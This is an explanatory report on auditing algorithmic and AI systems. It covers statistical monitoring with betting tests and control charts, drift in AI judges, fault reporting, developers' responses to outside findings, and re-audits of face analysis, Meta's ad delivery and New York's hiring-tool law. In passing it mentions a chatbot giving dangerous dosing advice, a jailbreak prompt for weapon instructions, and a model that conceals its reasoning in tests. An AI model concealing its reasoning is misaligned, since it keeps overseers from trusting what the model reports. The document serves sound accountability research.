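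Tests of real detectors often use too few harmless examples. *SITO* (2026) examined a commercial service that screens text for harm. In each of three categories, the service flagged none of the 115 to 118 harmless English examples, but its false positive rate could still have been as high as 3.2 percent. At that rate, if 1 percent of messages were harmful, only one flag in five would be correct. The harmless examples deliberately resembled harmful ones, so the service might do better on ordinary messages.

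When faults are even rarer, a tiny false positive rate can produce many more false alarms than real detections. *The First Positive* (2022) considers a test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test never gives a false positive, every positive result is correct, but if it gives one per 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9 percent of positive results are correct.

A detector's error rates can also change when the audited system does. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that an AI judge makes the same errors on different models. Suppose a chatbot's new version gives dangerous advice just as often as the old one, but its clearer wording cuts the detector's false positive rate from 1 to 0.8 percent. The flag rate then falls from 1.2 to 1.0 percent. An auditor who still used the old false positive rate would calculate that dangerous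 advice had almost disappeared. People therefore need to recheck the detector on each new version.

### False alarms from repeated tests

A conventional test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. If a company runs 24 independent monthly tests on a system that never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 percent.

The auditor could make each test stricter by dividing 5 percent by 24, to about 0.2 percent. This keeps the overall risk of a false alarm below 5 percent, but it makes real faults harder to detect, and the auditor has to fix the number of tests in advance. An auditor who adds a test after a worrying news story loses the guarantee. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that with no limit on the number of tests, a false alarm is eventually certain.

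### A test that works like a bet

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that an auditor can check after every new observation. An imaginary gambler who suspects that a system is unfair bets on its decisions before seeing them. If the system is fair, the gambler has no reliable way to make money, so a large fortune is evidence of unfairness.

For a hiring tool, the auditor draws one man and one woman at random from the applicants in each round. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each round changes it as follows:

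Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ × [1 + λₜ × (Mₜ − Wₜ)]

K is the gambler's wealth and t is the number of the round. M is 1 if the man passes and 0 if he fails, and W is defined the same way for the woman. The stake, λ, can be positive (a bet that men pass more often) or negative (a bet that women do). The gambler may use earlier results to choose λ, but must choose it before seeing the current pair.

The table works through six pairs with two fixed stakes:

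| Pair | Result | Wealth with a stake of 0.5 | Wealth with a stake of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the man passes | 1 × 1.5 = 1.50 | 1 × 1.25 = 1.25 |
| 2 | Both pass | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 3 | Only the woman passes | 1.50 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 1.25 × 0.75 = 0.94 |
| 4 | Only the man passes | 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.13 | 0.94 × 1.25 = 1.17 |
| 5 | Only the man passes | 1.13 × 1.5 = 1.69 | 1.17 × 1.25 = 1.46 |
| 6 | Both fail | 1.69 | 1.46 |

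The auditor stops and reports a difference when the gambler's wealth reaches 1/0.05 = 20. If men and women really have the same pass rate, the chance that this happens is at most 5 percent, however long the test runs.

To see why, imagine that 1,000 gamblers each bring $1 to a fair game in which nobody can go into debt. Because the game is fair, their expected total when they leave is still $1,000. If more than 50 of them typically reached $20 and stopped, those gamblers alone would hold more than $1,000. So on average, no more than one gambler in 20 can reach $20. Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. It holds at every moment of the game, so the auditor can look as often as they like.

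The stake affects how quickly the test finds a real difference. If the tool passes 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women, a gambler with a stake of 0.25 typically needs about 225 pairs to reach 20. With a stake of 0.5, the wealth hardly grows because losses cancel almost all the gains. Chugg and colleagues use an algorithm that adjusts the stake after each round based on past results. Halving the gap between the pass rates roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect it.

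With enough data, the test will also detect differences too small to matter, so Chugg and colleagues describe a version that allows a tolerance. An auditor could test the four-fifths rule in a similar way by replacing M − W with 0.8 × M − W and using only positive stakes. The gambler then profits, on average, only if women pass at less than 80 percent of the men's rate. With pass rates of 30 percent for men and 20 percent for women, detecting a violation would typically take about 1,100 pairs, because the women's rate is only 4 points below the 24 percent threshold, compared with 10 points below the men's rate.

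Comparing more groups also requires more evidence. An auditor who compares ten languages can run nine bets side by side, but can raise an alarm only when one of them reaches 9/0.05 = 180.

### How the betting test performed

Chugg and colleagues tried the method on data about credit defaults, public health insurance (from the US census), and private insurance. They trained ordinary prediction models whose average predictions differed between two groups by 0.03 to 0.09. For the credit and census data, they also made a fair version of each model by raising the predictions for the lower group until the averages matched. They ran each test 300 times on the fair and unfair versions.

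The researchers mainly compared the betting test with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to see how large a gap chance would produce. When they repeated the permutation test after each new batch of data, it sometimes detected a real difference sooner than the betting test, but only in cases where it raised false alarms more than half the time. Making it stricter with each batch reduced the false alarms but slowed detection. The betting test stayed within its false alarm limit and was almost always the fastest at any given false alarm rate.

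The researchers also switched from the fair census model to the unfair one after 400 rounds. The betting test's guarantee held, but even the stricter permutation test sometimes exceeded its limit. These experiments replayed existing data, so they don't show how the method would handle missing records or late outcomes in a live system. The paper relies on earlier work for comparisons with other sequential tests.

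### Faults that begin late

A long period without faults can delay the alarm. In the earlier example, a tool passed 30 percent of men and women for nine months, until a faulty update cut the women's rate to 10 percent for the last three. A gambler who always stakes a quarter of their wealth would typically lose almost everything in the fair months, because a win followed by a loss multiplies the wealth by 1.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.94. With 100 pairs a month, the gambler would recover to only about 0.85 times their starting wealth by the end of the year, and the auditor would not raise an alarm in that time.

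Chugg and colleagues' algorithm reduces this problem by lowering the stake when it finds no difference. But they warn that the test may miss a gap that opens and then closes.

Another option is to split the starting money into 24 equal purses and start betting with a new one each month for two years. The purse opened in the tenth month has no earlier losses to recover. It starts with 1/24 and has to grow 480-fold to reach 20 by itself, which would typically take about 154 pairs, so the alarm would come in the second month of the fault. The purses still add up to 1 at the start, so the chance of a false alarm over the two years is still at most 5 percent.

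Farran's monitor also combines many bets, and it estimates when the change happened. On a standard set of simulated changes, it detected about as many as the best existing methods did. But it took much longer to detect changes that affected only some kinds of input.

### Control charts and change detection

Factories have used control charts for about a century. An engineer plots a measurement at regular intervals and investigates any point more than three standard deviations from its usual level. If nothing changes, this produces a false alarm about once in 370 points, which is about every 31 years with monthly measurements and every 15 days with hourly ones.

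A control chart detects large changes quickly and small ones slowly. Suppose 100 women apply each month and 30 percent normally pass, which puts the chart's lower limit at about 16 percent. If the pass rate fell to 10 percent, the next month's point would almost certainly fall below the limit. If it fell to 25 percent, each month's point would have only about a 2 percent chance of falling below the limit, so detection would take around four years on average.

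Change-point methods add up small departures from the usual level instead of judging each month separately. With about the same frequency of false alarms, a cumulative method designed to detect a fall to 25 percent would take roughly seven months to do so. But someone must know the usual level and choose in advance what size of change to look for.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) used the same data to compare three methods for detecting when an AI judge, a model that grades chatbot answers, had changed its standards. After every five new answers, the judge regraded one of 200 answers that had fixed human grades. Each test covered 1,200 new answers, and the judge changed after the first 300. Li ran each test 60 times.

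The changes were a newer version of the judge that graded more leniently, stricter grading instructions, and an artificial drop in the judge's scores. The table gives the share of runs in which each method detected the change, and the median delay, measured in number of new answers.

| Method | False alarms with no change | More lenient version | Stricter instructions | Artificial drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
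| Betting test | 3% | 97%, after 498 | 97%, after 370 | 97%, after 120 |
| Ordinary test, repeated on recent data | 75% | 73%, after 130 | 73%, after 138 | 73%, after 40 |
| Page–Hinkley, a cumulative change-point method | 8% | 8%, after 555 | 65%, after 530 | 100%, after 295 |

The ordinary test looks fastest, but it raised an alarm before anything had changed in 16 of the 60 runs. The Page–Hinkley method rarely raised false alarms but missed most of the subtle changes. It did better on a second dataset, where it detected the lenient version in 40 percent of runs, compared with 83 percent for the betting test. Li designed this version of the betting test and tried only one length of test, so other settings may favour the older method.

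These results support using a betting test when an auditor needs a firm limit on false alarms and doesn't know when a change might happen. A control chart is simpler and may be enough for large, sudden failures. If a day's delay could lead to deaths, the auditor may prefer a more sensitive method and accept more false alarms.

### Has the system changed, or have its users?

An alarm doesn't show why the measurements changed, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes in the users as well as the model among the possible causes. Suppose an auditor measures how often a chatbot gives dangerous health advice in January and again in December:

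| | Share of conversations, January | Dangerous, January | Share of conversations, December | Dangerous, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 80% | 0.05% | 40% | 0.10% |
| Complicated questions | 20% | 0.30% | 60% | 0.40% |
| All questions | 100% | 0.10% | 100% | 0.28% |

The overall rate has risen by 0.18 percentage points. To see how much of this comes from the users, the auditor can combine January's error rates with December's mix of questions:

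0.40 × 0.05% + 0.60 × 0.30% = 0.20%

Even if the chatbot had not changed, the rate would have doubled from 0.10 to 0.20 percent because people asked harder questions. The remaining 0.08 percentage points of the increase came from worse answers to the same kinds of question.

The auditor could instead combine December's error rates with January's mix, which gives 0.16 percent and attributes only 0.06 percentage points to the chatbot. Both splits are valid, because the decline in the chatbot's answers adds more errors when more people ask complicated questions. The auditor should choose one method before seeing the results, or report both.

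The one-year plan would not collect enough data for this analysis. At 60 random conversations a day, readers would expect to find about two dangerous answers in January and five in December. Numbers this small could easily differ by chance, and splitting them by type of question would make them even smaller.

Replaying old prompts, as in the tests for silent updates, can provide more evidence. The auditor sends January's questions to December's version of the chatbot, and December's questions to January's version if it is still available, so that both versions answer the same questions. Lee and Wong (2026), in *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, suggest that services that divide requests among several models do a similar check by sending a small share of requests to all the models. The service can then tell whether a model has got worse or is receiving unsuitable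 requests. They have tested this only in a simulation.

Replays work best for single questions. In a long conversation, each user message after the first depends on the chatbot's last answer, so the messages in an old transcript may make no sense as replies to a new version.

Auditors can also choose a measure that an expected change in the population doesn't affect. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) proposes a monthly betting test for models that predict which borrowers will default. The test takes the number of defaults as given and checks whether the model's scores pointed to the right loans. A recession that multiplied every borrower's odds of default by the same factor would not trigger it. But the test would also miss a model that ranked borrowers correctly while underestimating the risk of all of them, so the lender would need a separate check on the total number of defaults.

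### Late outcomes, new definitions and missing comparisons

Careful analysis cannot fill every gap in the evidence. One gap arises because the outcome of a decision may not be known for months. Suppose 5 percent of a lender's borrowers default, spread evenly over the two years after they borrow. If a new model is no better than the old one, only 1.25 percent of the borrowers it approves will have defaulted six months into their loans. An auditor who compared this with the 5 percent for older loans would wrongly conclude that the new model had cut the default rate by three-quarters.

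Comparing both groups six months after they borrowed would be fairer, but it would miss problems that appear later. An auditor can watch for faster signals, such as missed payments or a change in who applies. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) emphasises that many such changes are harmless, and that monitors should look for those that worsen a system's performance. But nobody can confirm that a fast signal predicts defaults until the defaults occur.

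Definitions can change too. If clinicians decide in July that advice on megadoses of vitamins counts as dangerous, the chatbot's recorded rate of dangerous advice will rise in July. To compare the two halves of the year, they have to relabel a sample of the earlier conversations under the new definition. If the company has deleted those conversations, the auditor should report two separate series instead of combining them.

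An AI judge's standards can change without anyone intending it, for example through a silent update. Regrading Li's fixed answers reveals such a change, just as relabelling old conversations does for human readers in the one-year plan, but the judge has to regrade enough answers. In one experiment, Li made the judge harsher without changing the product. With 200 fixed answers and a regrade after every five new ones, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. With 50 fixed answers and a regrade after every 20, it wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48.

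A missing comparison group is the hardest gap to fill. If a company repairs its chatbot after an unusually bad month, the next month will probably look better even if the repair did nothing, because more ordinary months tend to follow extreme ones. The company could release the repair to a random half of its users first and compare the two halves for a few weeks. If the fault is too dangerous to leave unrepaired for anyone, the company should repair it for everyone at once, and the auditor will have to accept a less certain estimate of how much the repair helped.

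## Reporting findings, repairing faults and testing again

Measuring a fault helps the people it affects only if someone repairs it. An external auditor can't repair the system, because the company controls it. But the auditor can give the company enough evidence to act on, set a date, and test again to see whether the repair worked.

### From a finding to a repair

Suppose an auditor discovers that a public chatbot sometimes tells people who missed a dose of a blood thinner to take a double dose. The auditor first rates the severity of the fault. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists criteria for deciding which AI systems need outside checks. Several also suit single faults, including how bad the harm is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they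 are. The dosing advice is severe even if it is rare, because a double dose can cause fatal bleeding. A slight bias in a hiring tool may do little harm to each applicant but affect thousands. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common way of reporting AI faults, records academics' advice to distinguish harm to individuals from harm to society.

The auditor then notifies the company, giving the exact questions and answers, the dates and the chatbot's version. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that the auditor also describe what evidence would show that the company has fixed the problem. For the chatbot, this could be a rate of dangerous answers below 1 in 2,000 relevant questions. Like the audit's pass marks, this standard should be set in advance.

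The notice should include a deadline, after which the auditor publishes the finding whether or not the company has acted. Security researchers already set such deadlines. Google's Project Zero team, for example, normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw. A long deadline makes sense if publication would help attackers, as with a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon. But nobody can exploit the dosing fault, and users are in danger until they hear about it, so the auditor should warn the public at once and give the company days instead of months.

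In its reply, the company can accept the finding or dispute it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish which recommendations they will adopt, by when, and who is responsible, then give regular progress updates. For technical disputes, Kalkar and colleagues propose a panel of auditors who had no part in the original audit. Unresolved findings would stay in the record, so a company could not remove one just by disputing it.

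Kalkar and colleagues propose releasing the results in tiers. The company and the body that oversees auditors would receive the full report. A business that builds on the developer's model would get the findings relevant to its product, and the public would get a statement of what the auditor examined, the overall result and its limits. For the dosing fault, that statement would be too vague, because patients need to know which advice to ignore. The company may also use its right to redact to remove further details. Charnock and colleagues warn that a contract with an exit clause could let a developer block adverse findings altogether.

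The company chooses the repair. It might retrain the model, add a filter, or stop the chatbot from answering questions about doses. Kalkar and colleagues would bar auditors from selling help with repairs to the companies they audit, because the auditors would then have to judge their own work.

Finally, the auditor should test again with the original questions and new ones the company hasn't seen, since a filter may block only the examples in the notice. The auditor should also check for side effects. For example, a company might stop a chatbot from recommending double doses by making it refuse every question about medicines, but then the chatbot couldn't tell a parent how much paracetamol is safe.

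The re-audit must be large enough to detect a failed repair. If the chatbot originally gave the dangerous advice in 1 of every 1,000 relevant questions, an unrepaired version would still have a 74 percent chance of answering 300 test questions without an error (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). By the rule of three, the auditor would need about 6,000 correct answers in a row to show that the rate had fallen below 1 in 2,000.

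### What another auditor needs to repeat the test

A different auditor may carry out the re-audit, perhaps years later, so the original report has to contain enough detail for them to repeat the measurement.

| What the report should contain | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The system's version, settings, filters and connected tools | The second auditor tests a different system. |
| The exact inputs, or the rule for sampling real records, with dates | Easier questions make the system look repaired. |
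| The definition of a fault, the instructions to the people who label answers, and any cut-offs | A looser definition makes the rate fall. |
| The number of cases tested, the number of faults, and the cases left out | Nobody can tell whether a change is larger than chance would produce. |
| Which tests the auditor planned in advance and which came later | One striking result out of many attempts looks like a firm finding. |
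| What the auditor could not examine, and why | Readers take "not tested" to mean "passed". |

A confidence cut-off can greatly change a measured error rate. Using its own version of an outside test, IBM reported that its face analysis software misjudged the gender of 3.46 percent of darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, measured 16.97 percent. IBM had counted only answers in which its software was at least 99 percent confident, whereas Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer.

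Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be an acceptable conclusion, so that a company can't pass an audit by withholding information. They cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside software firm for data about its algorithm. When the state's auditor asked for data, the agency did not provide complete and credible records in time, which delayed later audits.

The auditor could publish half of the test questions and deposit the rest with a regulator or university, so that the company cannot train its system on the questions used in the re-audit.

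Published tests of AI models rarely come close to this standard. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a collection of 101,955 results for 5,816 models, mostly from standard benchmarks. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders supplied an average of 16.6 percent of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and the developers supplied none. For 98.2 percent of the model-benchmark pairs in the collection, only one party had reported results, so they could not be compared with another party's.

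A repeatable report can still have no effect if nobody has to use it. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that evaluations must inform decisions as well as be technically rigorous. A report on a hiring tool could therefore state who will decide whether to suspend the tool and what result would lead them to do so.

### Getting the finding to the right company

Unlike auditors hired by a company, uninvited auditors often don't know whom to notify when they find a fault. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) points out that many researchers never report the faults they find, or tell only one developer about a fault that affects several.

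Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Nine let the person reporting a fault make it public, eight coordinate with other organisations, and only three accept anonymous reports. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Only one system gives guidance on child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal for a researcher to keep or send, even as evidence.

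Longer forms don't necessarily collect the details a developer needs. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a fault they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, for example through the developer's website or another company's app. Of these details, most forms collect only the model's name. If the dosing fault arose only in a pharmacy's app, where the model follows the pharmacy's own instructions, the developer could test its public chatbot for weeks without reproducing the fault.

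The FLARE-AI form has six required fields and can send one report to several organisations. Longpre and Appel also propose a centre to pass reports to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that companies subscribe to labels. Meta, for example, would automatically receive any report tagged "Llama 3.3". These proposals would make it harder for a company to claim it did not know about a fault, but none would force it to reply.

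### How often AI developers respond in public

For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for developers' replies. They collected reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed down the findings.

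| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings in 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that also met criteria for significant risk, which the researchers had set in advance | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

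A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly connected it to the finding. By this standard, only 25 of the 179 findings received a response, and the other 154 (86 percent) did not.

The 86 percent figure covers only serious findings about identifiable systems. Most of the 1,120 findings did not call for this kind of repair, so the figure does not mean that developers ignored 86 percent of everything outsiders reported.

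A missing public response also doesn't prove that the company did nothing. It might have fixed the fault quietly to avoid publicizing a weakness, or told the evaluator in private. It might have announced a new safeguard without mentioning the evaluation that prompted it, which would not count under the study's definition. A newer model may have solved the problem, or the company may have had good reasons to reject the finding. Companies had much less time to respond to reports from August 2026 than to those from 2023. Reports often fail to reach the right place, so some developers may never have seen the finding.

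Companies' release notes can't reliably show whether faults were repaired, since most of the providers Abraham and Bucknall scored don't use them to describe such changes. The 25 documented responses may also include repairs that didn't work. The study therefore measures how often outsiders can see a response, and the share of faults that companies repaired could be much higher or somewhat lower than 14 percent. To find out, someone would have to repeat the original tests on the current systems, which is possible only if the 449 reports contain enough detail.

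Governments responded only slightly more often. The Belfer Center researchers found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings (19 percent), and only one case involved binding action. They also compared evaluation organisations with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that modelling formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up on those used in these industries could make developers respond more consistently.

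### Testing face analysis software a second time

Gender Shades, an audit begun in May 2017, led to one of the first studies of what companies did after being audited. For the audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of members of parliament, chosen to include similar numbers of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. All three programs made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

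On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent the paper to the companies with the company names removed. The New York Times reported the results, with the names, on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version of its software 66 days after the researchers sent the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs, which they had not shared with any company. They added two companies to the original audit's list, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the overall error rate and the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates.

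| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three audited companies. Amazon's software still misclassified 31.4 percent of them.

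The audit may not explain the whole difference between the two sets of companies, because nobody chose at random which companies to audit. Amazon and Kairos had no 2017 results, so they may have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the first audit, which means the publicity had already reached Kairos. Five companies are also too few to rule out other explanations, such as the size of their research teams.

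IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates, which is some direct evidence that it mattered. But the study can't separate the effects of the private notice, the press coverage and the embarrassment of doing worse than a competitor, because all three companies experienced them together.

The repair improved guesses of gender, but that did not mean face recognition in general had become fair. In 2019 the US standards institute NIST tested 189 programs on a range of tasks. When programs had to judge whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the program. IBM also created a privacy problem while addressing bias, because it assembled a more diverse collection of faces from photographs on the website Flickr without the consent of the people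 who had posted them.

### Testing Meta's repair of its housing advertisements

In 2022 Meta settled with the US Department of Justice, which had accused it of discrimination in housing advertisements. Journalists and academics had been publishing evidence of bias in Meta's advertising since 2016. Even when an advertiser chose a balanced audience, Meta's software could show the advertisement mostly to one race or sex. Meta had also settled with a fair-housing group in 2019, but a later outside audit still found bias in the tools that settlement covered.

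The 2022 settlement set a numerical target. For each housing advertisement, Meta compares the people who could have seen it with those who did, and calculates the "variance" between the two. If men and women should each receive half of the views but men receive 40 percent, the variance is:

½ × (|50% − 40%| + |50% − 60%|) = 10%

Meta had to keep the variance by sex within 10 percent for 91.7 percent of advertisements shown at least 1,000 times, and the variance by estimated race within 10 percent for 81 percent of them. It built a system that checks who is seeing an advertisement and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to correct an imbalance.

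The consulting firm Guidehouse checks compliance every four months. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse receives only totals from Meta and recalculates the variance from them. It runs no advertisements of its own, so it has little way to check whether the totals are correct. It also gets no information about costs.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system without Meta's help. They ran six advertisements, including ones for a hair product, golf and a university, each with and without the correction, which they switched on by labelling the advertisement as housing. They repeated this for race and sex with three audiences, which gave 36 pairs.

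The correction did what the settlement required. It reduced the variance by race from above 10 percent to below 10 percent in all 18 pairs that measured race, and to below 5 percent in 15 of them. The variance by sex needed less correction because it was already below 5 percent in 15 of 18 pairs.

These figures may overstate the system's performance. Imana and colleagues couldn't see the target mix of people that Meta used, so they estimated it by averaging the results of the corrected advertisements, which made those results likely to fall close to the estimate. The tests are strong evidence that the correction moved very different advertisements towards a similar mix of people, but weaker evidence that this was the target mix.

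The correction also reduced the number of people the advertisements reached by 9.8 percent on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12 percent. These results are largely the same effect, since every advertisement had a budget of $20. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, the number of people reached fell in both of the groups compared. The correction therefore made delivery more equal partly by showing the advertisement to fewer people.

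The settlement's measure can't detect this, because it counts views instead of people. If Meta showed an advertisement for a job or a flat once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the views would be evenly split between men and women. The target also gives every advertisement the same weight, however many people see it, so Meta could meet the target for race while leaving the largest 19 percent of advertisements uncorrected. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of all views. Imana and colleagues describe this as a loophole but do not show that Meta used it.

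The researchers also tried a simpler method, dividing the same $20 equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men and running a separate campaign for each. In the great majority of comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's correction did. Meta's design therefore caused the loss of reach, and a settlement that also set a minimum number of people to reach might have prevented it.

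Meta has voluntarily extended the correction to job and credit advertisements, where no court-backed target applies. When the researchers labelled the hair advertisement as housing, 43 to 44 percent of its views went to Black users. When they labelled it as a job or credit advertisement, the figure was 55 to 60 percent, close to the 60 to 65 percent without any correction. This test used only one advertisement, but it suggests that the voluntary version was much weaker.

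### When organisations abandon an algorithm

Some faults are too fundamental to repair, and some critics object to a system's purpose rather than its error rate. More accurate face recognition would not satisfy tenants who don't want their landlord to scan their faces at all. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 systems that critics had asked organisations to stop using and found that organisations had abandoned 24 of them in at least one place.

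The campaigns tended to pass through similar phases. People discovered that the system existed or caused harm, then gathered and publicised evidence. The organisation then answered its critics and decided whether to keep, repair or drop the system. The last phase covers what happened to the system and the people it had affected.

Most of the organisations that abandoned a system did so by choice, often after publicity. Two weeks after a critical story by the Associated Press, Oregon's human services department decided to end a four-year pilot of software that predicted child abuse. Chatbots and other systems that the public used directly tended to be abandoned faster than systems that governments used to make decisions about people, who often didn't know the software existed. Critics who spoke only privately with the company were less likely to get results.

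Courts could force an unwilling organisation to stop, but this took years. After an algorithm cut people's home care in Idaho, their lawyers spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts before reaching a settlement.

Abandoning a system rarely helped the people it had already harmed, because organisations usually did not reopen past decisions. Employers, for example, did not look again at CVs that their software had rejected. However, British exam boards replaced all the grades that an algorithm had assigned, and Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care it had cut, although hundreds of others received nothing. A developer can also keep selling a product that one customer has dropped. Palo Alto ended its contract with the crime-prediction company PredPol, but dozens of other US cities still had contracts, and the company later changed its name.

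The study can't show how often campaigns succeed or what makes them succeed. Johnson and colleagues picked cases with enough public information to reconstruct events, which favours cases that journalists covered. A system that a company quietly dropped after an internal audit would probably not appear. Organisations also seldom explained their decisions, and some may have had financial reasons they did not mention.

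### What came before the changes

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies, along with work by journalists, regulators, consultants and others, and concluded that only some audits lead to consequences such as a redesign or a ban. The cases above offer some clues about which audits do.

| Case | Publicity | Legal force | Precise measure | Second test | Result |
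|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis | National press named the companies | None | Error rate for each group | Same photographs, 15 months later | Large falls in error on the tested task |
| Meta's housing advertisements | Years of press and academic audits | Settlement with the Justice Department | Variance in views | Checks every four months, plus one uninvited test | More balanced views, but fewer people reached |
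| Abandoned algorithms | Common | In some cases | In some cases | Not part of the study | 24 of 40 systems dropped somewhere |
| Serious findings about frontier models | Published reports, with varying press coverage | One case of binding action among 211 findings | Varied | No formal duty to retest | 25 of 179 findings with a documented response |

Publicity came before change in most of these cases, but it isn't enough by itself. The reports in the Belfer Center study were also public, yet few of their serious findings received a documented response. The face analysis audit was unusually easy to report because it reduced each product to a few numbers, ranked three competitors and found a fault that any reader could understand. A report that a model sometimes conceals its reasoning in artificial tests is harder to turn into a headline or a ranking.

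Legal force seems to matter most when a company has little commercial reason to act. Meta's correction was much stronger for housing advertisements, where it had a legal target, than for jobs and credit. But the settlement was enforceable only on what it measured, and it did not require Meta to reach as many people as before. Even without a law, a precise measure can lead a company to improve only what is measured. The face analysis companies improved the score that an auditor had published, while NIST found large disparities on a task that the audit had not covered. A re-audit should therefore repeat the original measure exactly and add at least one other that the company has not been trying to improve.

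It is less clear whether expecting a second test encourages companies to make repairs. In the face analysis case, all three companies had updated their software before the re-audit, so the re-audit revealed the improvement but may not have caused it. A regulator could investigate this cheaply with hiring tools. After a round of audits, it could tell a random half of the employers whose tools failed that an auditor will repeat the test in six months, then retest all the failed tools.

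## Whether required audits and inspections reduce harm

Most of the repairs described so far followed audits that people chose to do because they suspected a problem. A legal requirement also applies to companies that nobody suspects, and some of them will do no more than the law demands. To judge such a law, it helps to distinguish four outcomes: a company had an audit, the auditor found a fault, the company repaired it, and fewer people were harmed. Officials can easily count audits, but many audits may lead to very few repairs.

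Suppose a city law requires audits of 1,000 hiring tools, 100 of which have a serious fault. If half of the employers comply, auditors catch 60 percent of the faults in the tools they examine, and employers repair half of the faults caught, the law leads to 15 repairs (100 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5). The city could report 500 audits, but 85 faulty tools would still be in use.

Some employers may also fix or drop a bad tool before an audit. To count that benefit, researchers have to compare applicants covered by the law with similar people who were not.

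### New York's hiring law

New York City makes employers publish a yearly bias audit of certain hiring software, but they can keep using the software even if it scores badly. The law relies on applicants to read the audits and avoid employers with biased tools, which is supposed to push employers to buy fairer ones.

Applicants would first have to find the audits. In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). They found that 18 employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted the required notice telling applicants about the tool, and 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

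The 95 percent of employers without a posted audit did not necessarily break the law. It applies only to software that "substantially assists" a decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its software does. If two employers use the same product, it's possible that only the one that gives the score more weight needs an audit. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover it, might be waiting for an auditor, or might have paid for an audit and kept the result private. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

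An employer with a bad audit result has a financial reason to hide it. A published audit could serve as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more than the fine for one continuing violation, at most $547,500 a year. Several auditors told the researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Published audits therefore probably show better results than unpublished ones.

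Auditors also had trouble doing the work. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. The companies that sell hiring software held much of the data, but the law puts duties only on employers, so auditors had to persuade the vendors to cooperate. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed that half were women. Another auditor said the rules on choosing data were so loose that a dishonest auditor could pick records that "would give stellar results". Some interviewees had seen benefits, such as clients who started to document their AI systems properly. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these problems are.

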